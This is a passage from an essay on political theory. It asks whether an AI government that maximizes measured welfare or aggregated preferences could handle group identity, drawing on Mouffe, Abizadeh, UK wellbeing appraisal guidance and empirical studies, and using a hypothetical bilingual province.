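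Tanesini makes a related complaint in *In search of community*. Focusing on Mouffe, she argues that discussions of political community treat difference as a kind of separation. She thinks these discussions share an everyday impulse with skepticism about other minds, the philosophical doubt that we can ever know what another person thinks or feels. The two language groups differ, but that doesn't mean there is a barrier between them. A minority speaker and her majority-speaking neighbor may understand each other perfectly well when they talk about the price of fish or the state of the road.

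So an identity does need a difference from others. The forty differ because other languages exist, and they would still differ if everyone who spoke those languages lived abroad and wished the forty well.

### A political group needs a "they"

Mouffe writes that a "we" "can exist only by the demarcation of a 'they'". *Le don d'hospitalité* (Deleixhe 2019) attributes the same view to David Miller, Alasdair MacIntyre and Dominique Schnapper, who, like Mouffe, doubt that democracy could work on a world scale, and sets out their shared reasoning. Democracy requires enough solidarity for people who lose a vote to accept the result and not secede. Solidarity requires a shared identity, which always belongs to some people in particular and so has to be defined against an Other. Humanity as a whole has no Other, so they conclude that it cannot produce this solidarity and that a worldwide democracy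 is a contradiction in terms.

The theorists were writing about democracies, but an AI government would also want some residents to put up with rules they dislike. If the reasoning is sound, an identity shared by the sixty and the forty would require a contrast with people outside the province.

Deleixhe distinguishes a moderate version of the thesis from a strong one. In the moderate version, a group defines itself by contrast with another group, and the two may get on well or badly. In the strong version, a group defines itself only by opposition, so its outsiders are enemies. The strong version is linked to the claim that any "they" can become an enemy.

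#### Abizadeh's reply

Abizadeh finds two arguments behind the moderate version. One comes from the German philosopher Hegel. In Deleixhe's summary, a self first tries to assert itself by claiming authority over objects, but objects can only reflect the image it already had of itself. It needs recognition from another consciousness, which must be free because acknowledgment from someone the self dominates is worth nothing to it. The other argument, from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, is that people become full human agents by acquiring a language, which they do in dialogue with others, so a person forms her identity together with other people.

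Laid out premise by premise, both arguments have the same shape:

- An individual self needs another self, either to recognize it or to talk with it.
- A collective is a self of the same kind.
- So a collective needs another collective.

Abizadeh does not dispute what Hegel and Taylor say about individuals, but he argues that extending it to collectives is a compositional fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. For example, each of the forty needs about eight hours' sleep a night, but the group itself does not need sleep.

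The step also fails here because an individual has to look outside herself for another self, whereas a group already contains many. As Deleixhe reports the argument, a collective can replace recognition from outside with recognition from its own members, and the dialogue that forms its identity can take place among them. A girl in the province learns the minority language from her grandmother, a neighbor scolds her in it, and her cousins teach her which jokes are funny and which are rude. By the age of ten she knows who "we" are, and she may not yet have met a clerk. She will come to feel loyal to these people because she grew up among them. *Parameters of a National Biography* takes a similar approach in international relations, examining how a community forms its identity from the inside, in its own time and space, rather than in relation to external Others.

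Abizadeh leaves open which kind of recognition binds people more tightly, because he regards that as a question of fact. Groups that face a rival could turn out to hold together better than groups that do not. Rivals would then be useful, and leaders might seek them out, but a group could still exist without one.

Abizadeh thinks the thesis is false, and blames two modern ideologies for making it seem obvious to so many people. One treats state sovereignty as indivisible, and so fuses internal sovereignty (final authority within a territory) with external sovereignty (independence from other states). The other, nationalism, ties national identity to sovereignty. Together they make a nation seem by its nature to face other nations, as a state faces other states. He replies that these connections are contingent. If the province were the only inhabited place on earth, somebody could still have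 the final say over its language rules, and its people could still regard themselves as one people.

#### What Mouffe could answer

Mouffe could reply that she does not build her case on Hegel or Taylor, so the compositional fallacy is not her mistake. The charge that she confuses difference with alterity does apply to her, but she can partly answer it with her view that every political order excludes somebody. The forty might form a "we" around their grandmothers' kitchens without needing the sixty as a "they". Once they ask the public offices to change, though, they are asking to change something the sixty also use and pay for, and some of the sixty will resist. On this defense, a group acquires a "they" when it enters politics, whether or not it needed one to exist.

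This seems right about many political groups. It also changes the claim, because the group now has opponents as a result of the dispute over the offices, and could lose them when the dispute ends. Suppose the forty won bilingual offices two generations ago and nobody wants to go back. They still speak their language, teach it and use it at funerals. Mouffe calls practices "social" when they are so settled that people no longer notice that anyone decided on them, and she says the border between the social and the political keeps moving. She could therefore say that the forty have stopped being a political group.

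In that case, a political group needs a "they" mainly because of what Mouffe means by "political", so the claim doesn't show whether the forty would miss their opponents. She does think that the need for collective identification is permanent, but the bilingual province meets that need without a quarrel. To show that people would look for a new "they" after the old dispute ended, she would have to show that belonging to a group satisfies them only while the group is fighting someone. Neither the constitutive outside nor her account of order establishes that.

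### When the "they" is the group's own past

Even if a group needs an Other, the Other may not have to be anyone alive. Deleixhe reports this as Abizadeh's reply to Mouffe's version of the thesis. Mouffe wants adversaries rather than enemies, so she gives up the idea that a "we" forms through real violence against a real group. In her version, the Other only has to contradict the "we", so that the group's members learn what they stand for. A mythical figure, an imaginary picture of the community or a past generation could do that.

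He adds that even if Mouffe is right about how groups form, her theory doesn't support excluding people. Agonism only makes sense if several collective identities share one democratic space without trying to expel each other. A group might want to absorb the others by stripping them of the features that mark them as different, but that would assimilate them without expelling anyone. This may reassure a believer in world democracy, but it would do less for the forty, who are afraid of losing those features.

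European integration is the usual example of a "they" in the past. *What Is the Other of Europe?* (Prozorov, 2014) reviews the scholars who defend this idea. Ole Wæver proposed that the Other of today's Europe is "its own past which should not be allowed to become its future", meaning the Europe of rival sovereign states that kept going to war. Thomas Diez argued that groups that set themselves apart from their own history tend to be less hostile to outsiders than groups that set themselves apart from people in other places. A group that fears its own former conduct can't easily blame it on a neighbor. Heikki Patomäki gave two national examples, post-Nazi Germany and post-apartheid South Africa, which held public hearings for truth and reconciliation. Alexander Wendt, who believes a world state is inevitable, answered the objection that it would have no Other by saying it could define itself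 against the anarchy that came before it.

These scholars also found that Europe had not fully succeeded in this. Diez conceded that Europeans were again defining themselves against Islam, Turkey, Russia and the United States. Chris Browning studied the European Union's dealings with Russia over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory affected by the Union's 2004 enlargement, and concluded that the wish for a secure border kept undermining the wish for an open one. Pertti Joenniemi suggested that once Europeans believed they had overcome their past, they no longer felt a need to criticize themselves and began to look down on countries they saw as still stuck in it.

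Prozorov goes further and argues that nobody could define themselves against the past alone. He draws on Alexandre Kojève, a twentieth-century interpreter of Hegel, who held that people make history by negating what exists for the sake of a future they want, so negation needs something in the present to act on. In Kojève's story of the master and the slave, the slave has to fight the master, who embodies slavery, because rejecting the idea of slavery is not enough to put it behind him. Prozorov concludes that whoever rejects a past will find somebody in the present who stands for it. His main example is the former Yugoslavia, whose wars reminded Western Europeans of what they thought they had left behind. He treats NATO's 1999 campaign in Kosovo as an attack on a regime that embodied their own past. A world state would do the same to people who opposed its existence.

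This is the best answer available to Mouffe, though Prozorov does not offer it on her behalf. Its weak point is the premise that historical action is always negation. Kojève in effect defines historical action that way, so the conclusion that it is always directed at living people nearly follows from the definition. A province that resolved never again to imprison people without trial could keep that resolution by building courts, and it would have nobody to fight unless someone wanted to restore the old practice. The European cases support the weaker claim that people who reject a past are often tempted to see it in others, especially when they have grown pleased with themselves. Prozorov himself says that violence need not follow, and that it depends as much on how the others respond as on the original rejection.

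Abizadeh's point about a rejected past might extend to rejected values, so that a group could define itself only against cruelty or corruption. Mouffe has a good answer to this. She thinks the we–they distinction survives in supposedly consensual politics by moving into morality, where a struggle between right and wrong replaces the one between left and right. An opponent in a moral struggle is seen as evil, and nobody grants an evil opponent the right to keep fighting for his position. Defining a "we" by the values it rejects might therefore produce worse hostility than an ordinary dispute between parties. This depends on whether there are people who hold the rejected values, and whether the group decides that it knows who they are.

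A political group does not logically need a "they" made up of living people. But groups that make claims on shared institutions usually acquire one, and groups that define themselves against a past or a value run some risk of doing so.

### Any "they" can become an enemy

Mouffe takes this claim from Schmitt and tones it down. Deleixhe traces Schmitt's version back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes argued that without a government to protect them, people who want to preserve themselves and don't know what others intend will end up attacking each other.

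Abizadeh objects that this does not follow. If I know nothing about a stranger, I cannot rule out that he is kind or would help me. To conclude that there will be war, Hobbes has to add that people also seek glory, which makes them rivals from the outset. According to Deleixhe, Hobbes and Schmitt thus assume that human nature contains the hostile motives they had promised to explain. They turn a reasonable factual question about when meeting a stranger leads to confrontation into a doctrine that everyone treats the stranger as an enemy.

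Mouffe avoids this mistake by claiming only that a "they" *can* become an enemy, once the "we" feel threatened by it. But almost nothing could count against a claim this cautious. If the sixty and the forty lived side by side for three hundred years without a quarrel, she could still say that the possibility had been there all along. An AI government, or any other kind, would need to know how often a "they" becomes an enemy and what makes it more likely, just as a town needs to know how often houses burn down to decide how many fire engines to buy.

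"Group loyalty" can refer to both affection for one's own people and hostility to others, and part of the answer depends on separating the two. Freud thought that the affection came more easily when there were outsiders to receive the hostility, but either can exist without the other. Suppose the province has money left over for a library. One of the sixty votes to spend it on majority-language books because those are the books she reads. Another votes to close the minority's reading room, although he gains nothing by it and the money would go unspent. Only the second voter is hostile, but if the forty lose both votes, the results will look much the same to them.

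To tell the two motives apart, we would have to let people choose separately whether to help their own group and whether to harm the other, and see what they do when either choice means giving something up. Laboratory experiments can do this by having people divide money between groups. Mouffe's example of Yugoslavia cannot separate the motives, because once a war has started both lead people to fight. Even a man who only wants to protect his village will pick up a gun. Her example shows that a familiar difference can turn into enmity, but not that fondness for one's own group brings hostility with it, and the argument against an AI government depends on something closer to the second claim.

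Deleixhe also draws on Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that a foreigner who arrives in another country has a right to hospitality. This right only obliges the hosts not to treat the newcomer as an enemy, and they may send him away if he does not behave peacefully. Like Hobbes, Kant started from the fact that nobody knows what a stranger intends, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody may assume the worst. Deleixhe thinks that a community can form its identity through the way it takes newcomers in. If a family who speak a third language moved to the province, the residents would learn something about themselves from how the clerks received the family. The newcomers would be a "they" at first, but after some years the residents might see them as neighbors, even if they still had an accent.

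Deleixhe offers this partly because he thinks Abizadeh's argument, though successful, has a troubling consequence. If a community needs no Other, it can in principle absorb everyone and treat every difference as internal. Nobody is then foreign enough to make members question whether their own arrangements are sensible. Following the French philosopher Claude Lefort, he argues that democracies depend on being unsettled in this way, because it stops one group or ideology from taking over. So a community might be better off with strangers even if it could survive without them. These strangers are guests and critics, and the community doesn't need to hate them.

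### What is left of the case against an optimizer

Suppose that only the claim about difference survives, so that a group needs something to differ from but does not need opponents. To see how this affects the argument, we can give the province a different history. Until forty years ago, a governor ran it by decree. His police opened letters and arrested people who complained, whichever language they complained in. When he fell, the residents came to think of themselves as the people who had got rid of him. Every spring they open the old police archive to visitors, and schoolchildren read aloud from the letters. All hundred residents belong to this "we", and its "they" is the period of the governor's rule.

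An AI government could do rather well with such a group. The residents want the archive kept up, the letters left sealed and a holiday in spring. Granting these wishes takes nothing from any other group, so the AI can count them one by one and get the right answer. Mouffe's view that one side in a political struggle must be defeated would not apply. If people drew their main sense of belonging from attachments like this one, the AI could raise incomes and look after the archive, with little trouble from the residents' passions.

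Suppose instead that the sixty think of themselves as the people whose language the state uses. For them, a bilingual sign is a loss, however little it costs, because they value the absence of the other language. No policy can satisfy both them and the forty. An optimizer would have to choose, and whether it could even register what each side stood to lose depends on how it treats a group's relative standing, which is a separate problem. The case against an AI government is therefore much stronger in a society where many groups are like these sixty than in one where most are like the governor's former subjects. We can't learn from Mouffe's theory which kind of society we live in. We could if every "we" needed a living "they", because then all groups would be like the sixty.

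Some of the case survives even in the province with the archive. The governor's clerks are still alive, and some draw pensions. If Prozorov is right about how people treat a rejected past, the residents will eventually notice the clerks and may want their pensions stopped. A system that maximized measured welfare would probably refuse, since a retired clerk's income counts as much as anyone else's. The residents might then ask why their government was protecting the governor's men.

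The forty could also still ask the offices to acknowledge them, since people can want acknowledgment without having an enemy. The move to step 4, that an optimizer leaves group demands unanswered, thus depends on whether the system can recognize a demand that people make as a group, not on the "they". Step 5, that passions turn against the system, is weakened more, because Mouffe explains hostility by a threatening "they", and the only "they" the residents have is dead.

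An AI government that worked like an insurer might do without a "we" of any kind, but the comparison breaks down over the language of the offices. Deleixhe considers whether people could support each other through an arrangement like insurance, which they join because it benefits them. It would be absurd, he says, to claim that he must feel loyal to the company that insures his car. He rejects the idea because it would reduce democracy to the protection of private interests and leave no self-government. A welfare-maximizing government might accept that, and might ask only that residents treat it as a reliable insurer. But a dissatisfied driver can change companies, while the forty have only one tax office and have to speak to it in some language.

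The governor's former subjects would have a further reason to hesitate, because they had rejected rule by someone who decided for them and did not have to answer to them. An AI government might never open anyone's letters, and might choose better policies than the governor or any elected council, but it would also decide for them. If they had no way to dismiss it, some of them would see in it the same kind of rule that the archive records.

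## Measured welfare and the standing of groups

An AI government that maximizes measured welfare chooses between the sixty and the forty by comparing two totals. What each side stands to lose affects the choice only if the totals include it, and that depends on what the designers decided to measure.

### What goes into the sum

The objective is easy to write down:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Each u is one resident's measured welfare, n is the number of residents, and W is the total that the system tries to maximize. A point counts the same whoever gains it, and one resident's gain can outweigh another's loss.

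The u's could be incomes, which are easy to record. They could be years of life adjusted for health, as in many decisions about medical spending. Or they could be people's own ratings of their lives. Britain's statistical office asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, how worthwhile the things they do seem, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) relies mostly on the first question. Its unit is the WELLBY, a change of one point in life satisfaction for one person for one year. According to HACT, a British housing charity, the recommended value of a WELLBY is £13,000, within a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a language rule lowered the life satisfaction of each of the forty by 1.5 points for a year, the loss would be 60 WELLBYs, or £780,000, which an official could compare with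 the cost of translators.

The method assumes that a move from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a move from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change is worth the same to everybody. HM Treasury acknowledges both assumptions. Nobody can check the second directly, because nobody can feel another person's satisfaction. If minority speakers had learned not to complain, they might report a small drop where the sixty would report a large one, and the system would count their loss as smaller.

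Life satisfaction is also a coarse measure for a problem like office signs. HM Treasury warns that small and uncertain benefits are unlikely to show up in people's answers. A woman who visits the tax office once a year might leave feeling insulted and still give her life the same rating in the next survey. However, the guidance also links wellbeing to trust in institutions, influence over decisions and living in a cohesive community, so a slight that affected any of these could eventually lower the score.

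HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which sets the rules for appraising public spending, describes value for money as a "balanced judgement". British officials rank the options by their measured benefits, then weigh the benefits they cannot price, the risks and the effects on different social groups before they recommend one. Ministers set the objectives and take the decision. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the wellbeing guidance would change, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 text and said the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The AI government considered here would decide by measured benefits alone, without the judgment that British officials and ministers add.

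### The language rule in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. They show the change in life satisfaction, in points, from the current arrangement, in which clerks speak whatever language they like. One official language makes the offices quicker and cheaper for everyone and adds 1.0 point for each of the hundred residents. Two official languages add only 0.6 each, because of the taxes for translators and the extra paperwork. The total gain is therefore 100 points with one official language and 60 with two.

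So far nobody minds which language the offices use. Now suppose that the forty feel slighted when the offices use only the majority's language, and that each of them loses 1.5 points as a result. The total for one language falls from 100 to 40, so two languages now have the higher total. Then suppose that the sixty resent sharing the offices and lose 0.5 points each. The total for two languages falls from 60 to 30, and one language has the higher total again. If the minority's loss now rises to 2 points each, the total for one language drops to 20, and the choice returns to two languages.

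| Who minds | Loss to each of the forty under one language | Loss to each of the sixty under two | Total, one language | Total, two languages | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | One |
| The forty | 1.5 | 0 | 40 | 60 | Two |
| Both groups | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 30 | One |
| Both, the forty more | 2.0 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | Two |
| Both, the sixty more | 2.0 | 0.7 | 20 | 18 | One |

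Each rule has the same practical effects in every row, including the cost of translators and the length of the queues. Only the strength of people's feelings about the rules differs, and this changes the result four times.

If each of the forty loses *a* points under one language and each of the sixty loses *b* points under two, two languages win whenever *a* is greater than 1 + 1.5*b*. If resentment takes another tenth of a point from each of the sixty, each of the forty must lose another 0.15 points under one language to offset it, because there are fewer of them. Members of smaller groups must each lose more to change the rule. If only three of the hundred residents spoke the second language and the others didn't mind sharing, each of the three would have to lose more than 13 points, but the scale has only ten.

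The second row supports the case for the optimizer. The forty wanted the offices to use their language, and a system that added up individual scores granted this because the old rule hurt them. This counts against step 4, the claim that such a system leaves group demands unanswered. The forty may still not be content with the reason, since they had asked for the rule as people who belong in the province and the system granted it because they were unhappy.

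### A score that rewards hurt

In the third row, each of the forty ends up 0.5 points worse off than under the muddle. Suppose a schoolteacher among them understands how the system works. She gives talks about what it means that the offices don't use their language, and her neighbors begin to feel this more sharply, so that another year of majority-language offices would lower their welfare by 2.0 points each. The system switches to two languages, and each of the forty now gains 0.6. Her neighbors feel little of the extra hurt, because the rule that would have caused it is gone.

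The sixty can do the same. Once a newspaper has persuaded them that a bilingual counter is a humiliation worth 0.7 points, the offices go back to one language. Over the five rows, the province's best available total falls from 100 to 20. The teacher and the newspaper's editor may believe everything they say, but the system still rewards them for making their neighbors and readers more unhappy about each other.

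Residents could also exaggerate. HM Treasury notes that surveys asking what people would pay for something are open to strategic answers, particularly when respondents can guess the survey's purpose. A question about life satisfaction has the advantage of mentioning no policy, but it would lose much of that advantage in a province where everyone knew the answers decided the language of the tax office. An AI government might catch some exaggeration by comparing answers with behavior, such as whether residents who report being miserable sleep badly or move away. This method would not work against the teacher, whose neighbors really do feel worse.

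Time also matters, because people get used to many changes. In the second row, where the sixty do not mind sharing, one language yields 400 points over ten years without discounting, and two yield 600, if the hurt never fades. If the forty get used to the rule after two years, one language yields 880. A system that expected them to adapt would therefore wait for the complaint to die down. But HM Treasury also reports that people adapt little to situations that regularly draw their attention, and notes research suggesting that they do not get used to noise. The forty may stop noticing a majority-language sign unless somebody points it out every week, so they have a reason to keep pointing it out if the system decides by total welfare.

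If Mouffe is right about how identifications form, politics partly shapes what people feel about a sign. The optimizer needs to know those feelings before it can choose, but its way of choosing gives people a reason to alter them. A designer could remove this incentive by refusing to count feelings about other groups. This would produce the result in the first row, where one language wins by 100 to 60 and the forty have no way to register an objection.

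### Putting identity inside utility

Economists have an answer to the complaint that they ignore identity, which is to include it. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, start from utility, the economist's number for how well off a person is by her own lights. They write it as

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

where aⱼ is what person j does, a₋ⱼ is what others do, and Iⱼ is her identity, or self-image. Identity in turn depends on the social categories she puts herself and others into, on how well she matches the ideal for her category, and on whether she and others behave as people in their categories should. A category can also have a higher or lower status, which raises or lowers the self-image of its members. The forty's sense that the offices treat them as guests would fit in Iⱼ without difficulty.

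Their simplest model has two people and two activities. Both people think of themselves as Green, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One, but the second person prefers Activity Two. Each person gains V from doing the activity she prefers. If the second person does Activity Two, she loses Iₛ because she has violated her own idea of how a Green should behave, and the first person loses Iₒ because another Green has violated it. The first person can then respond, which restores her identity, but she loses c and the second person loses L.

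In the province, everyone might have learned that a proper citizen speaks the majority language at a public counter. A woman in the queue would rather speak her own. If she does, the man behind her feels something is wrong and may sneer. She will use the majority language if the sneer is a credible threat (c is less than Iₒ) and would hurt enough to outweigh the pleasure of speaking her own (V is less than Iₛ + L).

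Akerlof and Kranton then ask what a government could do. A high enough tax on the man's sneer would remove the threat, and she would speak as she likes. The total for the pair would go from V to 2V − Iₛ − Iₒ, which is an improvement if V is greater than Iₛ + Iₒ. With V at 1.0, Iₛ at 0.2 and Iₒ at 0.5, the total would rise from 1.0 to 1.3, so a welfare-maximizing government would tax the sneer. If a campaign then persuaded the man that her language has no place in the office, and his loss Iₒ rose to 0.9, the tax would reduce the total from 1.0 to 0.9, and the government would leave the sneer untaxed. She would lose her protection because he had changed, even though she was as fond of her language as before.

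Akerlof and Kranton recognize this danger, noting that a rhetorical campaign can increase the two losses and bring more conformity. They describe politics as often "a battle over identity", in which leaders try to change what people want, and their examples include both fascist leaders and Gandhi's Salt March. They connect the model to the economist Amartya Sen's paradox of the Paretian liberal, since a government cannot protect the man from what he hears and also protect the woman from his response. Whether his discomfort should count at all is a question about hostile preferences that arises for any rule that adds up what people want.

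So the formal objection to an optimizer fails, because a designer can give identity a place in each person's score. Measuring how much identity matters to people is much harder. To show that such motives are common, Akerlof and Kranton telephoned 70 households in Fremont, California, and described a carpenter who baits a newly hired woman paid three dollars an hour less than he is. Of the respondents, 84 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that he did this because he felt less masculine when a woman did the same job, and 36 percent because he feared for his wage. Their guesses about an invented man suggest that people find such motives natural, but a government would need to know how strong the motives were, in points it could compare with the cost of a translator.

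### When one group's gain is another's loss

Some of what the minority wants, such as tax forms its members can understand, takes nothing from the majority. But if both groups care about rank, or about whose language counts as the province's real one, the minority can gain standing only if the majority loses it.

HM Treasury considers a version of this for individuals. It cites evidence that relative position can matter more than absolute position, and observes that if wellbeing depended only on comparisons of wealth or status, one person's wellbeing could improve only if someone else's fell. It replies that much of life is different, because better relationships and better mental health also benefit the people nearby. This is a good reply about life as a whole, but it does not cover the part of a dispute that is about rank.

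Purely relative standing can count in W without affecting the choice. Suppose one official language puts the sixty on top, which adds 0.5 to each of their scores, and puts the forty underneath, which subtracts 0.75 from each of theirs. The gains and losses are 30 points each and cancel out. With two official languages nobody is on top, and standing again contributes nothing. One language therefore wins on convenience, by 100 to 60, even though W includes the humiliation of the forty.

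Suppose that, compared with equality, each person gains 0.5 points when their group is on top and loses 0.5 when it is underneath. In a population of sixty and forty, putting the larger group on top gives the sixty 30 points and takes 20 from the forty, so it raises total welfare. The usual reply is that losses hurt more than equal gains please, a pattern that HM Treasury also reports. If losses count double, moving from equality to putting the majority on top gives the sixty 30 points but takes 40 from the forty, so the system will keep equality. But if the majority is already on top, moving to equality takes 60 points from the sixty and gives the forty only 20. An optimizer that counted losses this way would therefore protect whatever ranking it inherited.

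A designer could subtract a penalty for inequality between groups from the total. In the third row of the table, the average gap between the two groups is 1.5 points under one language and 0.5 under two. Having two languages scores higher only if the penalty is more than 10 per point of gap. No survey could show whether the penalty should be 5 or 15. The penalty would also increase the reward for cultivating hurt, because a group that felt worse would widen the gap.

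### Offering money for a sacred value

An optimizer could instead keep one language and compensate the forty. Whether this would calm them is a question of fact, and Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested something close to it in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They put hypothetical peace deals to three groups living in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

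Every deal asked people to make a concession they were known to oppose. The researchers first separated "moral absolutists", who would never make the concession however great the benefit to their people, from those who were only strongly against it. Absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers on the question of land, 54 percent of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly four in five refugees on the right of return.

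Each participant then saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The first was the bare compromise, such as Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in a two-state settlement. The second added a material benefit, in this case $1,000 a year from Israel to each Palestinian family for ten years. The third replaced the money with a symbolic concession, a formal declaration that Israel was giving up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank. The researchers measured participants' anger, disgust and support for violent opposition.

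Non-absolutists opposed the deal less when money came with it, as an economist would expect, but the money made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It cut the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly in half among the students, and reduced the odds of intense support for a violent response to a quarter among the settlers. People did not think the symbolic deals were any more likely to succeed, so the concession seems to have mattered for its own sake.

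These findings support Mouffe where the forty resemble the absolutists. Suppose half of them do, and the system pays each of the forty a sum meant to be worth 0.5 points. If the payment eases the loss of twenty people by 0.5 and deepens that of the other twenty by as much, the government has spent the money without reducing the total loss. The findings fit a theory of pure passion awkwardly, though, because the absolutists followed a principle about what may be exchanged for what, and they responded to evidence that the other side had also given something up. The findings also partly favor the optimizer, since more than half of the settlers were not absolutists, and compensation helped them. A system that used the study could offer money to some people and symbolic concessions to others.

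The experiments asked people in one of the world's most bitter conflicts about imaginary deals over their own homes and holy places, so a milder dispute, such as one over office signs, might not produce any absolutists. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on the will to fight, warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire, but it accepts that calculation also plays a part in conflicts between groups. The review draws partly on Atran's own interviews, so it is not an independent check.

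### A tax that left most people better off

The absolutists refused money whose value they knew, whereas people in France turned down a gain that most of them did not believe in. The country's carbon tax rose from €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018 and was due to reach €86.20 by 2022. The government dropped the increases in November 2018 after mass protests by the Yellow Vests, a movement that arose while fuel prices were high.

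A few months later, in February and March 2019, Douenne and Fabre asked a representative sample of more than 3,000 French people about a different design. It would add a further €50 per tonne, or about €0.11 on a litre of petrol, and pay all the revenue back as €110 a year to every adult. Richer households burn more fuel, so they would pay more tax but receive the same payment. The researchers estimated from household budget data that 70 percent of households would gain money. Only 14 percent of respondents thought their own household would, and 10 percent approved of the reform.

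An optimizer that measured income would have passed this tax. It would also have been right about most people's incomes when those people were wrong, which is a serious argument for measured welfare. If it had measured life satisfaction, the case would be less clear, because people who believe a tax has made them poorer may feel worse even if their income has risen.

Douenne and Fabre also studied why people were so pessimistic. Respondents given new information tended to dismiss good news about the tax and take in bad news correctly, especially if they already opposed the tax or felt close to the Yellow Vests. Mouffe's supporters could take this as evidence of identification, since people seem to have judged the figures partly by whose side they were on. But *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022) lists distrust and uncertainty as possible explanations alongside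 motivated reasoning. A person who has lost money from earlier fuel taxes has an ordinary reason to doubt a government that promises her a gain.

Another part of the study supports the optimizer's case. The researchers also randomly assigned respondents to versions in which only the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent received the payment, so someone at the 35th percentile of income might see a version that paid her or one that did not. By comparing such people, they estimated that coming to believe she would gain made a person 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. Being convinced that the tax would cut emissions made her 40 points more likely to accept it. In the version for the poorest fifth, 43 percent of eligible people accepted the tax, compared with 36 percent of ineligible people. This raw gap was much smaller, presumably because many people who were due a payment still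 did not expect to come out ahead.

So these voters responded strongly to their interests once they believed those interests were at stake. If the French result applied to the province, the residents would care about higher incomes, but some would refuse to believe in the gains. A system with a better record than French governments might persuade more of them, but it would have to do so while a movement was telling them that the figures were false. In France, the people closest to the movement were the hardest to convince.

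### Life satisfaction and elections

Passions would be less of a threat to a welfare-maximizing AI's rule if raising people's life satisfaction made them content with whoever governed them. Ward (2015), in *Does happiness affect how we vote?*, compares four decades of general elections in European countries with life satisfaction surveys from the same countries. He finds that "good times keep incumbents in office, misery throws them out". He controls for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all of them in the same year, and the economic variables that such studies usually include. A change of one standard deviation in a country's wellbeing over time is associated with a swing of about 8.5 percentage points in the governing parties' vote, according to Research Council's *It's happiness, stupid*. In *Happiness and voting* (2020), the published version of the study, life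 satisfaction explains more of the variation in that vote than the standard economic indicators do.

Ward's finding seems to support a government that maximizes life satisfaction, and it suggests that one that maximized only income would be maximizing the wrong thing. Mouffe could accept the second point, since she has always said that voters care about more than their economic interests. But Ward adds life satisfaction to income, and a person can be satisfied with her life for reasons unrelated to belonging to a "we", such as her knee no longer hurting. Elections that follow the general mood are also awkward for Mouffe, who thinks people vote because a party gives them an identity they can value.

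The elections also cannot show what happens to a slighted minority, because the study uses national averages. In the second row of the table, having one official language would leave each of the sixty 1.0 points better off and each of the forty 0.5 points worse off, raising the province's average by 0.4. Going by Ward's result, a party that introduced the rule could expect to gain votes, even though two in five residents had become less satisfied with their lives.

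Ward has since found that unhappier counties in the United States were more inclined to vote for anti-establishment candidates, including Bernie Sanders in the Democratic primaries. A supporter of measured welfare would say that these counties needed happier residents. Mouffe would say that unhappiness has no political direction until a candidate tells people who "we" are and who is to blame. The county results fit both accounts, and they do not show whether the unhappy people in a county were the ones who cast those votes. To test the accounts against each other, researchers would have to ask the same voters how satisfied they were with their lives and whether they thought the country looked down on people like them, then compare how well each answer predicted their vote.

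## Aggregated preferences and the vote

A government can find out what a language rule means to people by asking which rule they want, instead of looking for its effects on their life satisfaction. An AI government that maximizes aggregated preferences would do this. Asking people sounds more democratic than adding up wellbeing scores, because a resident's opinion counts even if the rule makes no difference to her own life. For example, a retired woman among the forty may never visit the tax office again but want bilingual counters for her grandchildren. A count of preferences includes her wish, but a measure of welfare reflects it only if the outcome makes her more or less satisfied.

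### Combining what people want

The best-known argument for adding preferences up comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out before they criticize it. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough for a number, Uᵢ(x), to represent how much person *i* wants outcome x, even when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that the AI's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that everybody has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Finally, suppose that whenever every person prefers x to y, the AI prefers x too. Harsanyi proved that the AI must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

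U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

He also argued that the weights should be equal. Someone who was neutral about risk and equally likely to turn out to be any resident would choose the policy with the highest average.

The formula has the same form as the welfare total, but its numbers represent people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own good, from all-things-considered preferences, which include her moral and social views. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted short stories, most may say yes, but their answers do not show whether they think it would be right. As with life satisfaction, nobody can check that one person's numbers mean the same as another's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that any such comparison needs its own moral justification.

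A system could avoid the problem by using only the order in which people rank the options. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, in effect does this. According to research that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, pooling many people's judgments in this way is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. In the province, the residents might rank three options like this:

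| Voters | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixty | One language | Two languages | Clerks decide |
| The forty | Two languages | Clerks decide | One language |

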